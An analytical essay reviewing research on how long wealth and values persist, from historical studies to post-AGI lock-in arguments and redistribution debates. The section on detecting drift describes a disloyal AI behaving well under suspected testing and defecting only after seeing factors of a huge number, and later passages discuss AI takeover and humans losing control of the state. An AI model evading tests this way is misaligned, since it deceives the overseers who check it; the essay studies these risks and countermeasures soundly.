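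The Florence data therefore mostly support Christiano's view that old distributions of wealth are a poor guide to the present, at least to which families are rich. The data don't show whether the city or the rest of the world would be different today if other families had been rich in 1427.

### A lottery for land

Rich families also differ from poor ones in education, connections and much else, so the Florentine data can't show how much of the link comes from money itself. An 1832 lottery in the US state of Georgia provides a better test. The state gave away land from which it was evicting the Cherokee. Officials drew names from one drum and slips from another, and 18,309 of the roughly 85,000 slips named a 160-acre parcel. Nearly every eligible white man took part, and a winner could sell his parcel without visiting it.

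In *Shocking Behavior*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2015) used the 1850 census to identify 14,306 men who had been eligible for the 1832 lottery and had young children at the time. Of these men, 1,758 each matched a single name on the published list of winners. Winners and losers had been alike before the lottery, but by 1850 the winners were about 748 dollars richer on average, roughly five years' wages for an unskilled labourer. Bleakley and Ferrie examined the winners' own wealth further in a companion paper, *Up from Poverty*, on whether poor men stay poor because they lack capital.

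Census records show no sign that the gain carried over to the next generation. Winners were no more likely than losers to send their children to school. Their sons had no more wealth in 1860 or 1870 and no better jobs in 1880, and their grandchildren were no more likely to be able to read. Yet in the same population, richer fathers tended to have richer sons. A 10 per cent difference in a father's wealth went with a difference of 1 to 3 per cent in his son's. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that this correlation comes mainly from other things that run in families, and much less from money alone.

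Division among heirs is part of the explanation. Splitting the winnings equally would have left each child only about 140 dollars better off, less than a fifth of the father's gain. The data can't firmly rule out a gain of that size in 1870, but they do rule out the larger gain each child would have had by then if the 140 dollars had grown at much more than 3 per cent a year.

Bleakley and Ferrie found only 37 per cent of the sons they looked for in 1870, and they could not trace daughters, who usually changed their surnames when they married. Errors in matching names would make winners and losers look more alike than they were, although they found a clear difference between the fathers with the same method. The Civil War is unlikely to explain the result either, because the smaller group of sons they traced to 1860 shows the same pattern.

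The size of the prize is a more serious limit. A parcel was worth about as much as the median family owned. Families might spend or divide a sum that size within a generation but keep a railway or a large company, which they can leave in a trust and pay managers to run.

### Slaveholding families after the Civil War

The American Civil War destroyed much larger fortunes. Before the war, about half of all wealth in the South was held in enslaved people, and 21 per cent of white households were slaveholders. Almost no slaveholders received compensation for emancipation. Between 1860 and 1870 the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38 per cent at the median and by 75 per cent at the 90th percentile.

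*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. The families with more slaves had lost far more by 1870. Their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other families by 1900, and their grandsons had completely caught up by 1940.

The census recorded wealth only from 1850 to 1870, so comparisons for later generations rely on other signs of economic position, such as schooling and white-collar work for the grandsons. In the working-paper version, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) reported that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts. Their published claim is that the grandsons caught up, which is safer to rely on.

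"Recovered" here means relative to other white Southerners. But Ager and colleagues find that by 1870 Southerners had at least 50 per cent less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. About a quarter of that gap remained among the Southerners' sons in 1900, and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. The working paper attributes this lasting gap mainly to the South's weak farming and the growth of Northern factories, which affected everyone in the region.

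Ager and colleagues give reasons to doubt that slaveholders' sons recovered because they had inherited business skills. The comparison families had been just as rich before the war, so they were probably about as capable. Overseeing gangs of enslaved workers also required different skills from bargaining with tenant farmers. And the recovery looks similar in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants or manufacturers who would have had business skills too.

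Marriage fits the evidence better. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, particularly those that had lost less than their own. These marriages could provide money for a new business or an introduction to an employer. According to the published abstract, marriage networks "may have aided" the recovery, but the data don't isolate their effect.

Most of these families also kept their land. Politicians discussed giving it to the people who had worked it as slaves, but by 1866 the chance of reform had passed. Land prices fell by 60 per cent in the main cotton states, but owners could still rent to tenants. Former slaveholders also kept much of their influence over the law. Southern legislatures gave landowners first claim when tenants owed money, and passed vagrancy laws that made it harder for freed people to leave.

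In Georgia, money gained by chance had no visible effect on the next generation, and in the wider South, families regained their position after losing most of their money. Both results suggest that something other than the money itself kept these families wealthy. But for the slaveholders, that includes land and political influence as well as personal qualities and friendships.

### Institutions that outlast fortunes

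Even if particular families rarely stay rich, the arrangements that made them rich can have lasting effects. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) studies a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Colonial officials required communities inside a fixed boundary to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines.

Dell compared places just inside the boundary with places just outside it. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher. The comparison assumes that places on both sides were alike before 1573, which is more plausible near the boundary than far from it.

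Dell traces the effect to land ownership, schooling and roads. The colonial state discouraged large estates inside the boundary because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, large landowners had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Places where land ownership was more concentrated therefore ended up richer. Dell compares large estates with exploitation by the state, not with a society of secure small farmers, so her results don't show that concentration is good in general, but they do count against assuming that more equal land ownership always leads to a better long-run outcome.

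Peru also shows why evidence on families can't settle the broader claim that past distributions had little lasting effect. A study that followed only the mine owners' descendants could find that they had lost everything and miss that the villages that supplied the workers remained poor.

### Wages and profits in industrial Britain

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-documented case of machines changing how a whole economy divided its income. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

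In Allen's account, new technology greatly increased the demand for capital. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high profits, and they reinvested enough to build the factories and railways the technology required. By about the middle of the century, the supply of capital had caught up with demand. Wages then began to rise in line with output per worker.

The length of the pause depends on how historians measure prices and wages, and some estimates show faster wage growth during those decades. Allen's model also leaves out trade unions, factory laws and wider voting rights, which may all have helped workers later in the century.

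If Allen is right, wages rose because factories still needed people, and the owners' saving eventually made workers scarce relative to machines, much as in the models above where the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Full automation would remove this mechanism, because a new factory would not need to hire anyone.

### What would change if labour had no market value

None of these societies had machines that could replace all human labour, so none shows what happens to fortunes when work pays nothing. They can still help us identify what made families rise and fall, and we can ask which of those causes depend on the value of work.

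**Skills and education** would stop mattering for income. Trammell and Patel expect the advantages that parents now pass on through knowledge, culture and genes to fade. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents own per child and what fraction of it they hand over. Inherited money would matter more than it did in Georgia, where Bleakley and Ferrie think such advantages did most to link the economic standing of fathers and sons.

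Personal connections would lose only some of their value. A well-connected family could no longer recover by finding its sons good jobs, but it could still get access to investments closed to others, marry into richer families or influence the law. Slaveholding families probably used these routes, among others.

**Division among heirs.** Families would still have to divide their fortunes, but how fast this shrinks them depends on how many children they have and whom the children marry. If two equally rich people marry and have two children, each child inherits as much as each parent had. If they have five, each child inherits two fifths as much. Fortunes shrink faster when rich people marry poor ones, because their children then share one fortune instead of two.

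The law could also prevent estates from being divided. Many Western countries once allowed a form of ownership called the fee tail, which forced each holder to pass an estate on intact, usually to a single heir. Most of these countries abolished it one or two centuries ago. The family trusts that Trammell and Patel expect owners to use are a weaker modern version.

Death forces wealth to change hands. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had planned to spend if they lived longer. If people lived much longer, their children might wait most of their lives to inherit, and owners could keep control of their wealth for centuries, or indefinitely if they never died.

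War and political upheaval can break up fortunes whatever the value of labour. Armies and legislatures took land from the Cherokee and ended slavery, and they could in principle take machines from their owners too. Trammell and Patel think such shocks could disappear if AI helped to lock in a more stable world. This claim about politics and technology can't be tested against the historical records.

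Without wages to save from, hardly anyone could join the group of large owners, but some would still drop out of it through war, bad investments or careless heirs. Ownership could therefore become more concentrated over time even if no single fortune were secure.

### Who owns company shares today

If the distribution of wealth does settle during the transition, the starting distribution matters. Trammell and Patel report how publicly traded shares were distributed among American households in 2023. The last column, calculated from their figures, compares each group's average holding with the average for all households.

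| Households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Average holding (all households = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 per cent | 54% | 54 |
| Next 9 per cent | 39% | 4.3 |
| Next 40 per cent | 6% | 0.15 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.02 |

On average, a household in the richest 1 per cent owned about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the poorest half. Even if holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient for stock would be 0.90, compared with about 0.75 for all wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. About 42 per cent of Americans owned no stock at all in 2022, although that proportion had been falling. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

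Estimates of total wealth are less certain than they look. Trammell and Patel first gave the US Gini coefficient for wealth as 0.83, citing a report by the bank UBS. They suspected an error and changed it to 0.75 after the report went offline. The figures for shares are from 2022 and 2023, so they miss any change from the later growth of AI companies.

Homes don't offset the concentration of shares as much as their current value suggests. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly modest houses that Trammell and Patel expect to be of little use in an automated economy. They point out that the median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture that might be more useful as a site for solar panels. This is a guess about future prices, and people with more money and free time might pay more to live in good places.

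### Private companies and the leading AI developers

Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel. They use Federal Reserve data on closely held shares and on the assets of non-financial corporations. If they divided the value of the shares by the value of the assets, the figure could have risen because investors became more optimistic about private companies, even if those companies owned no more of the country's machines. The data also cover all private companies, including family-owned supermarket chains as well as AI developers.

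AI developers have a mix of owners. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 per cent of the company and OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26 per cent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. A holder's percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares to others.

Anyone who owns Microsoft shares owns a small part of OpenAI, but this does little to spread ownership. If American households owned all of Microsoft in the proportions in the table, the poorest half would have owned about 0.25 per cent of OpenAI through it. Barriers also keep small investors out of private companies. Trammell and Patel observed in 2025, for example, that the sultan of Oman could invest in the AI company xAI while an ordinary American retirement saver could not.

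Ownership and control also differ. OpenAI's foundation can appoint the company's board, although it holds only about a quarter of the shares. At Meta, another AI developer, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes with a minority of the shares, because some of his shares carry ten votes each. A count of who receives the profits would therefore leave out much of what determines how these companies use their systems.

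It is also unclear whether AI developers will end up with most of the wealth from AI. Trammell and Patel note that the gains from railways went mainly to people who could now move goods cheaply, and much less to railway owners and engineers. They expect the owners of whatever AI needs or makes more useful to gain in the same way. These assets might include chip factories, power stations and land, or companies that do not exist yet. Current ownership is therefore better evidence of how concentrated ownership could be at the start of the transition than of who the owners will be.

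### The current division between wages and capital

In rich countries, capital has historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income. In 1939 the economist John Maynard Keynes remarked that this share was surprisingly stable, and it stayed stable until recently. According to Trammell and Patel, capital's share has now reached as much as 44 per cent in American business outside farming. For the economy as a whole, it is lower and has risen less.

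Workers in the United States still receive a large part of income, so the country is far from the position that models of full automation describe. The recent rise in capital's share could be an early sign of machines replacing people, but it could also come from companies facing less competition and charging higher prices. British experience also shows that profits can outpace wages for decades before wages start to grow again. Stronger evidence of replacement would be a continued fall in labour's share while firms added large amounts of capital, because in Allen's account capital accumulation ended the stagnation of British wages.

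## Technical analysis of whether values could be fixed for the very long run

In the past, families and rulers had little control over what their successors and supporters would want. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could give people that control. People could record almost any set of values exactly, then build an institution of AI systems that would pursue them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

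This claim is about what people with enough resources could do if they wanted to. Finnveden and colleagues only briefly discuss whether anyone will want to, and whether it would be good.

### Storing a goal without errors

Writing preserves only part of what a person thinks. The Bible's writers recorded too little of their reasoning for us to find out what they would have thought about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. These could be scans of human brains that run on computers, or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could then question the stored minds about situations the founders never considered.

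Computer memory occasionally develops errors, but comparing several copies can correct them. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, roughly what one estimate gives for ordinary memory. An archive of a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, would pick up about 120,000 errors a day. If the institution keeps five copies of every bit and resets them daily to the majority value, an error survives only when at least three of the five flip on the same day. The chance of one such error in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000.

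This calculation assumes that errors strike independently, but an earthquake can destroy all five copies at once. The institution would therefore keep the archive at several distant sites. If each of five sites has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any day, and repairs take a day, the chance of losing all five at once within a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Running a computation on several machines and taking the most common answer protects it in a similar way.

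Exact storage is the most secure part of the argument, but it would preserve a badly specified goal as accurately as a good one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions and values written as text don't represent well what people care about, and proposes explicit models of values that people can inspect and debate. Storing a mind avoids reducing its values to a formula or a text, but makes the goal harder for others to inspect.

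### Applying the goal and detecting drift

Suppose the founders want to preserve democracy, and centuries later people can copy their own minds. Someone has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. The institution could start up fresh copies of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. These fresh copies would not have lived through those centuries, but they would have to learn about the changed world before ruling, and what they learned could change their values.

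Finnveden and colleagues describe three ways to tell such a change from a sensible response to new facts:

- Compare the ruling with the original statement of the values, and look for a plain contradiction.
- Give an accurate summary of the ruling to a copy that has learned less, and ask whether it breaks a rule that the copy never wanted broken.
- Give several copies the same arguments in different orders, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

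The AI systems that do the institution's daily work would need other checks, because they have to keep learning. An AI working as an engineer might spend months on a design while a copy that had spent far less time on it approved each new idea. Other systems could restart often from a tested state. It is also easier to check that such a system intends to follow the central interpreters than to check that it shares every detail of a complicated goal.

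A disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. For example, it could wait to act disloyally until someone showed it the factors of a number too large for any tester to factor. The system could verify the factors by multiplying them, which would show that the situation was not a test. The institution would have to supervise systems closely whenever they received an unprecedented input, or read their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

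Majority votes and repeated tests work less well against a flaw that every copy shares. For example, the AI systems of an institution devoted to maximising happiness might find a seemingly convincing argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. If the argument persuades them because of a flaw in how they all reason, fresh copies will approve it too, and the institution will spend its resources on something its founders never wanted.

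An institution could respond with extreme conservatism, giving most of its AI systems narrow jobs and forbidding all of them to do anything that looked like philosophy. This might be hard to sustain alongside technological progress, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical problems. Finnveden and colleagues mention that the institution could stop technological progress as well. This would make stability easier to achieve, but it could waste most of what the founders hoped to gain from having power for so long.

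### Disasters and rivals

An institution with copies of everything it needs around the world could recover from any local disaster, but it might not recover from a global one. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years would be only about 37 per cent.

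The institution would therefore have to be sturdier than humanity is now, and there are good reasons to think it could be. The pathogens that cause pandemics don't infect computers. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

Human rivals threaten an institution only if they can gather enough force. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic power and has any number of loyal AI systems. If those systems staff the army, the police and the power stations, humans can't bring the institution down by strike or mutiny. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch every person.

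Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent hardware that may match a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produced. Constant surveillance would be affordable only if computing became much cheaper or the economy much larger. The researchers expect both, and they think the institution could use less surveillance if it concentrated on very destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel.

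They are most uncertain here about cybersecurity. Having many similar AI systems protects well against earthquakes, but one successful hack could work on all of them.

### How much the argument assumes

The argument depends on the following assumptions:

- **Capable AI.** AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't have to be superhuman.
- **Alignment.** Designers can give these systems goals close enough to the founders' own that any failures are accidental mistakes and never deliberate sabotage.
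- **Dominance.** One institution, perhaps created by most of the world's major powers, has no serious military or economic rival.
- **Determination.** The institution wants to keep its position and will pay the costs in money, growth or knowledge.

This is an easier version of the alignment problem than the one AI developers face. The systems need only human-level ability, and they can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution can ban less trustworthy competitors. The second assumption therefore depends on the third. A country in a close race might not have months to test each new system. If developers fail to solve alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. The distribution of wealth among humans would then matter much less.

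In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Hanson doubts the dominance assumption. It seems to him that a dominant power could arise only if a single AI rapidly improved itself far beyond all others, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which one system pulls far ahead, from "AI polytheism", in which many systems compete.

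In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers a dominant power reasonably likely, because even a small lead could grow quickly while AI speeds up its own development. He also describes how the world could become stable without one. Two countries could sign a treaty and build their armies' AI systems to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every country kept what it had. A country could also make threats it can't withdraw. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a country irrevocably committing to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction, even at great cost to itself. This might deter attacks for a long time, but a false alarm could start a war that nobody could call off.

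### Fixed wealth and changing minds

A fixed distribution of wealth would not by itself fix values, because even perfectly secure owners could change their minds about what to do with their wealth. Christiano has proposed an arrangement that would give them time to do so, which he calls decoupling deliberation from competition.

Deliberation here means working out what we want by thinking, learning and talking to each other. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. The two normally affect each other, because people who spend years trying to beat their rivals end up with different values. Stopping the competition would be very difficult, since even ordinary economic growth can give someone an advantage. Christiano suggests that two people, Alice and Bob, could instead hand the competition over to aligned AI systems that earn money for them and keep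 them safe. Once they have decided what they want, they would tell the systems how to use the gains.

If the plan works, Alice might hold 30 per cent of the world's resources for a century and end up with completely different values. To tie the resources to what she wants now, she would have to make a further choice, such as building an institution that enforces her current opinions.

Persuasion prevents a complete separation of deliberation from competition, because Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each also has a reason to manipulate the other. Bargaining is also difficult, because their AI systems compete at full speed while they deliberate slowly, and Alice or Bob may become far more powerful before they have agreed on anything. Both would have preferred to promise each other respect before either knew who would win, but by then it is too late. Christiano suggests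 that they could quickly make a minimal agreement not to look at the result of the competition until they have reached a better agreement.

Competition also corrects some mistakes. A community that reasons badly about the world would normally lose influence to others, but under decoupling it could keep its resources indefinitely. One reader replied to Christiano that our standards of reasoning may have spread mainly through conquest and rivalry, and that without these pressures they could drift like fashions in clothing. The reader guessed that we would lose well over half of the future's potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed about 20 per cent, half of it from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither had data to support a figure.

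Christiano thinks the main danger in that avoidable half is that people will lock in a poor view before they have thought enough. He attributes only a small part of this danger to totalitarian governments. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how individuals might lock in their own views. If people could edit their beliefs, a religious zealot might choose a faith that no evidence could shake, and social pressure might push others to make their political or moral opinions permanent. Parents who could design their children's preferences might lock those in too. Lock-in could therefore happen without a dictator, even if there were many owners with different views.

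A society's values can also persist after its wealth is redistributed or otherwise changes hands. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that values and institutions keep each other in place, and cites research tracing some present differences in values to institutions that vanished long ago.

### Competition between values

Owners who keep their values may still lose their resources to others. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* discusses "locust-like" values, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Someone with such values reinvests everything, while someone who cares about beauty or preventing suffering spends part of her resources on those things.

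Suppose locusts begin with 1 per cent of all resources and grow a thousandth of a percentage point a year faster than everyone else. Under the share rule from the economic models, they would hold half of all resources after about 460,000 years, unless growth ran out first. Once owners have claimed all the resources they can reach, a locust can expand further only by taking someone else's.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution could stop locusts before they became strong. They also think aligned AI systems might be equally good at making money and winning wars whatever their final goals, so people with other values could grow as fast as locusts for as long as they needed to. But someone who wants to relieve suffering now would have to delay doing so to keep up. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guesses that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of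 the future's value, but the commenter would want serious safeguards if attack in space turned out to be easier than defence.

### Internal politics and outside civilisations

Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it gradually stops working well and its users keep altering it. Immortality by itself is therefore weak evidence for stable values. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that human institutions change largely because new people join and existing members learn or quarrel, whereas an AI institution could restart its members from the same tested state. But software also fails when the systems around it change, so the institution would have to keep updating itself or keep much of its surroundings from changing.

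The evidence on how much ageing destabilises regimes is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators would gain far more from replacing disloyal supporters than from living longer.

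Copies of a leader might not be loyal to him. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a hypothetical Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People have goals that refer to themselves, so each copy might want to be the one in charge. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human brain could come into conflict for this reason, and they expect newly designed AI systems to be easier to control.

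Alien civilisations could end even a perfectly run regime. Hanson expects competition from them in roughly a billion years, and the models that Finnveden and colleagues use also suggest a wait of billions of years. Competition that late could stop lock-in from lasting for ever, but it is hardly a reason to doubt that lock-in could last a few million years. If defence is easy enough in space, a civilisation could keep its territory even after contact.

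### Whether anyone would do it, and whether they should

People may deliberately avoid locking anything in. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could never change. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. An institution could also resist all changes except those its founders approve of, such as changes that come from voting or moral reflection. Blocking all other changes would require many of the same means of control as a dictatorship, and Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to protect a long period of reflection could itself cause lock-in.

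Temporary power could also become permanent gradually. MacAskill describes a government that secures itself for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. After seventeen periods it would have lasted over a million years. If each period carried a 5 per cent chance of failure, the government would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved each period, its chance of surviving would be about 90 per cent, however long it continued. The scheme therefore works only if the risk per period keeps falling quickly, even as the periods get longer.

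*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values could become fixed in AI systems that allocate resources while human moral views continue to change. This could happen even if no founder wanted lock-in, but only if people lost the power or the will to replace the systems. Developers now replace their models often, so early choices will probably not last unless something stops the updates.

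Finnveden and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect lock-in. If there is a constant chance each year of entering a state that is very hard to leave, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 per cent per century, the cumulative chance reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 years. The argument fails if the yearly chance declines fast enough, but they note that a permanently low chance would mean society had already become stable in some way. They consider disagreement between powerful groups a bigger obstacle to lock-in than its cost.

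MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third, with most of that reduction coming from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement about likelihood and doesn't follow from the feasibility argument.

Lock-in could be good or terrible depending on what it preserves. A permanent ban on slavery is easier to defend than a permanent state religion. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI systems might matter morally, so repeatedly resetting and testing them could be seriously wrong, even for a good goal.

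### How long different features could last

A regime needs no new technology to last for decades, as many dictatorships and constitutions show. But to have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of failure below about 7 in 10 million, which is far more demanding. The table gives a judgement of what each feature would require, assuming capable AI arrives.

| Feature | For decades | For millions of years |
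|---|---|---|
| One owner's share of wealth | Plausible with secure property rights and careful saving | Unlikely while growth rates differ; possible once owners have claimed all resources and can defend them |
| One group's hold on power | Plausible, especially with loyal AI soldiers and officials | Feasible if alignment holds and the group is dominant or easy to defend |
| A simple rule, such as a weapons ban | Feasible with a treaty that each side can verify | Feasible with permanent enforcement, even if the AI systems judge some borderline cases wrongly |
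| A detailed set of values | Feasible if AI systems can learn and apply it reliably | Probably feasible on Earth for an institution that accepts stagnation; less certain for one that keeps learning |

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because that would not require further technological progress. Lasting billions of years would, since the society would have to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. At every timescale beyond a few decades, the argument is weakest on whether AI systems can keep learning without their goals changing.

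## Policy analysis of whether ownership could be changed later

An unequal distribution of wealth after the transition is locked in only if nobody later has both the power and the will to change it. An annual wealth tax could gradually reduce the inequality. Suppose everyone earns the same return and reinvests it, and each year a government takes 2 per cent of all wealth and divides it equally. The gap between each person's wealth and the average, as a multiple of the average, then halves about every 34 years. Someone who starts with a thousand times the average has about 130 times the average after a century, and twice the average after about 340 years.

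Taxing the original owners and distributing the revenue spreads ownership only if people save what they receive. If they spend it all, the original owners still hold all the wealth at the end of each year, however long the tax lasts. The policy also requires a government that can keep collecting the tax for centuries from owners far richer than most of its voters.

### Ordinary people's leverage

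The blogger L Rudolf L doubts that governments would stay willing to redistribute wealth. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, L Rudolf L's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* argues that modern states redistribute partly out of self-interest. A powerful country needs a strong economy, which needs educated workers who can move around and make their own decisions. Once people have that much economic importance, they demand democracy, and then a share of the wealth.

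If AI can do all the work, a state no longer becomes stronger by educating its people or keeping them healthy. A state that spends money on schools could fall behind a rival that spends the same amount on machines. People can also no longer threaten to strike, and a government with automated police and soldiers can enforce its decisions without anyone's cooperation.

L Rudolf L adds that newcomers would find it harder to displace the rich. Today talent is surprisingly hard to buy, because investors struggle to recognise the best people, and many of those people care more about their own projects than about pay. But anyone who can afford the computers could run copies of an AI system that does brilliant work. A small company with better ideas would then have little advantage over a large one with more machines.

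L Rudolf L's best case is an unchanging, richer and more unequal version of Norway, where AI takes the place of oil and everyone lives well from it. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, shows that a state can share income that doesn't come from its citizens' work, at least when strong institutions come first. But Norway still needs its citizens to run the country, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs nobody. He later reworked his argument for the essay series *Intelligence Curse*, whose name alludes to the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with large oil or mineral revenues to neglect their people.

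### Whether law and democracy follow ownership

The argument describes what states would have an incentive to do, but states don't always follow their incentives. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. They see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing indefinitely. In effect, the rich already enforce taxes on each other, because each one's taxes help pay for a legal system that pursues the others if they cheat.

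These transfers are encouraging but weaker evidence than they appear. Retired people vote, have children who work, and receive pensions that current workers hope to receive too. If nobody's labour mattered, retired people would lose the support of workers.

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, offers a more hopeful picture of decentralised power. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is named after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if their rights are clear and bargaining takes little time and money. AI agents that negotiate for people could greatly reduce both. For example, residents with a legal right to quiet could make the owner of a noisy data centre pay them, even if they owned no shares in anything, because their bargaining power would come from the law. But somebody still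 has to assign those rights and enforce them against the owner, so easier bargaining does not remove L Rudolf L's worry about the state.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets and democracy should govern even the far future, including the settlement of space. It notes that liberal institutions have already brought humanity through industrialisation, electrification and the digital revolution. But human labour stayed valuable through all three, so they are limited evidence about a transition in which it loses its value. *All Watched Over* (2026) concedes that concentrated power could be the default outcome, but insists that legislators and institutions can choose otherwise.

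Alexander lists eight reasons to doubt that today's inequality would last for ever, and thinks government intervention is "pretty likely". Governments will have many chances to regulate AI before it can do everything. If several companies and institutions have powerful AI, perhaps no single group could overthrow the state. Voters who tolerate billionaires because capitalism produces growth may be less willing to accept immortal people who own everything and do no work.

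Several of Alexander's other reasons concern how wealth might spread without deliberate reform. Rich people might split their fortunes among thousands of children, using artificial wombs and robot nannies. Cash payments would also let people start saving again after wages disappeared. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a 50,000-dollar payment would have 25 million dollars. Alexander doubts that large families would matter much, since some fortunes would stay intact. He also notes that early savers would become a new upper class compared with people born later.

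The disagreement is mainly about whether voters could still enforce their decisions. Alexander suggests examining the written rules that developers give their AI systems and asking whose instructions a system should follow when its developer and the government disagree. If the systems obey an elected government, their owners can't use them to resist taxes. But a leader who ignores elections could use the same obedience to stay in office.

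### Whether human property would survive

Debates about taxing the owners assume that there will be human owners to tax. In *Dos Capital*, which he wrote within a week of Trammell and Patel's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from their premises. But he thinks that the argument also relies on assumptions that they leave unstated:

- The world continues to support human life.
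- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans can still make sensible investment decisions when AI systems understand the world far better than they do.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely and without limit, even when someone claims to own a galaxy.

The proposed remedies also assume that a human government can still collect taxes. Mowshowitz finds this combination of assumptions implausible. He argues that AI systems would be the best investors, so if they could own property, they would eventually own nearly everything. If they could not, it would be hard for them to trade or for the legal system to keep working. He also quotes the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects humans' shares of capital and military force to fall to zero, and humans then to lose control of the state.

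Some writers think letting AI systems own property would protect people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Both sides would then gain far more from trading than from fighting, which would give them a reason to keep the peace. Mowshowitz fears that AI systems would eventually hold so much of the wealth that they could seize what humans had left while still respecting each other's property. The case for peace through trade is therefore strongest early on, while humans still have much to trade.

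Human governments could threaten owners too. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* imagines generals and members of Congress replacing a weapons company's directors and removing its private shareholders, while the AI that runs the company keeps making missiles. States that protect property now do better than states that seize it, but according to the essay this is because people have to create the wealth. Full automation would remove the state's reasons to respect shareholders and to invest in workers. If this is right, L Rudolf L's argument doesn't imply that today's owners would keep their position, because they would also depend on whoever controlled the army.

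Trammell and Patel claim only what follows if Piketty's model of inequality is right and AI eventually brings about growth driven by capital. They therefore need to discuss only worlds in which ownership still means something, and it would be unfair to accuse them of predicting that property will survive. But limiting the claim in this way does not settle how much weight such worlds deserve in a decision today. A person who gives them a 20 per cent chance should count only a fifth of the benefit that a tax reform would have in them, and might find preventing an AI takeover more urgent.

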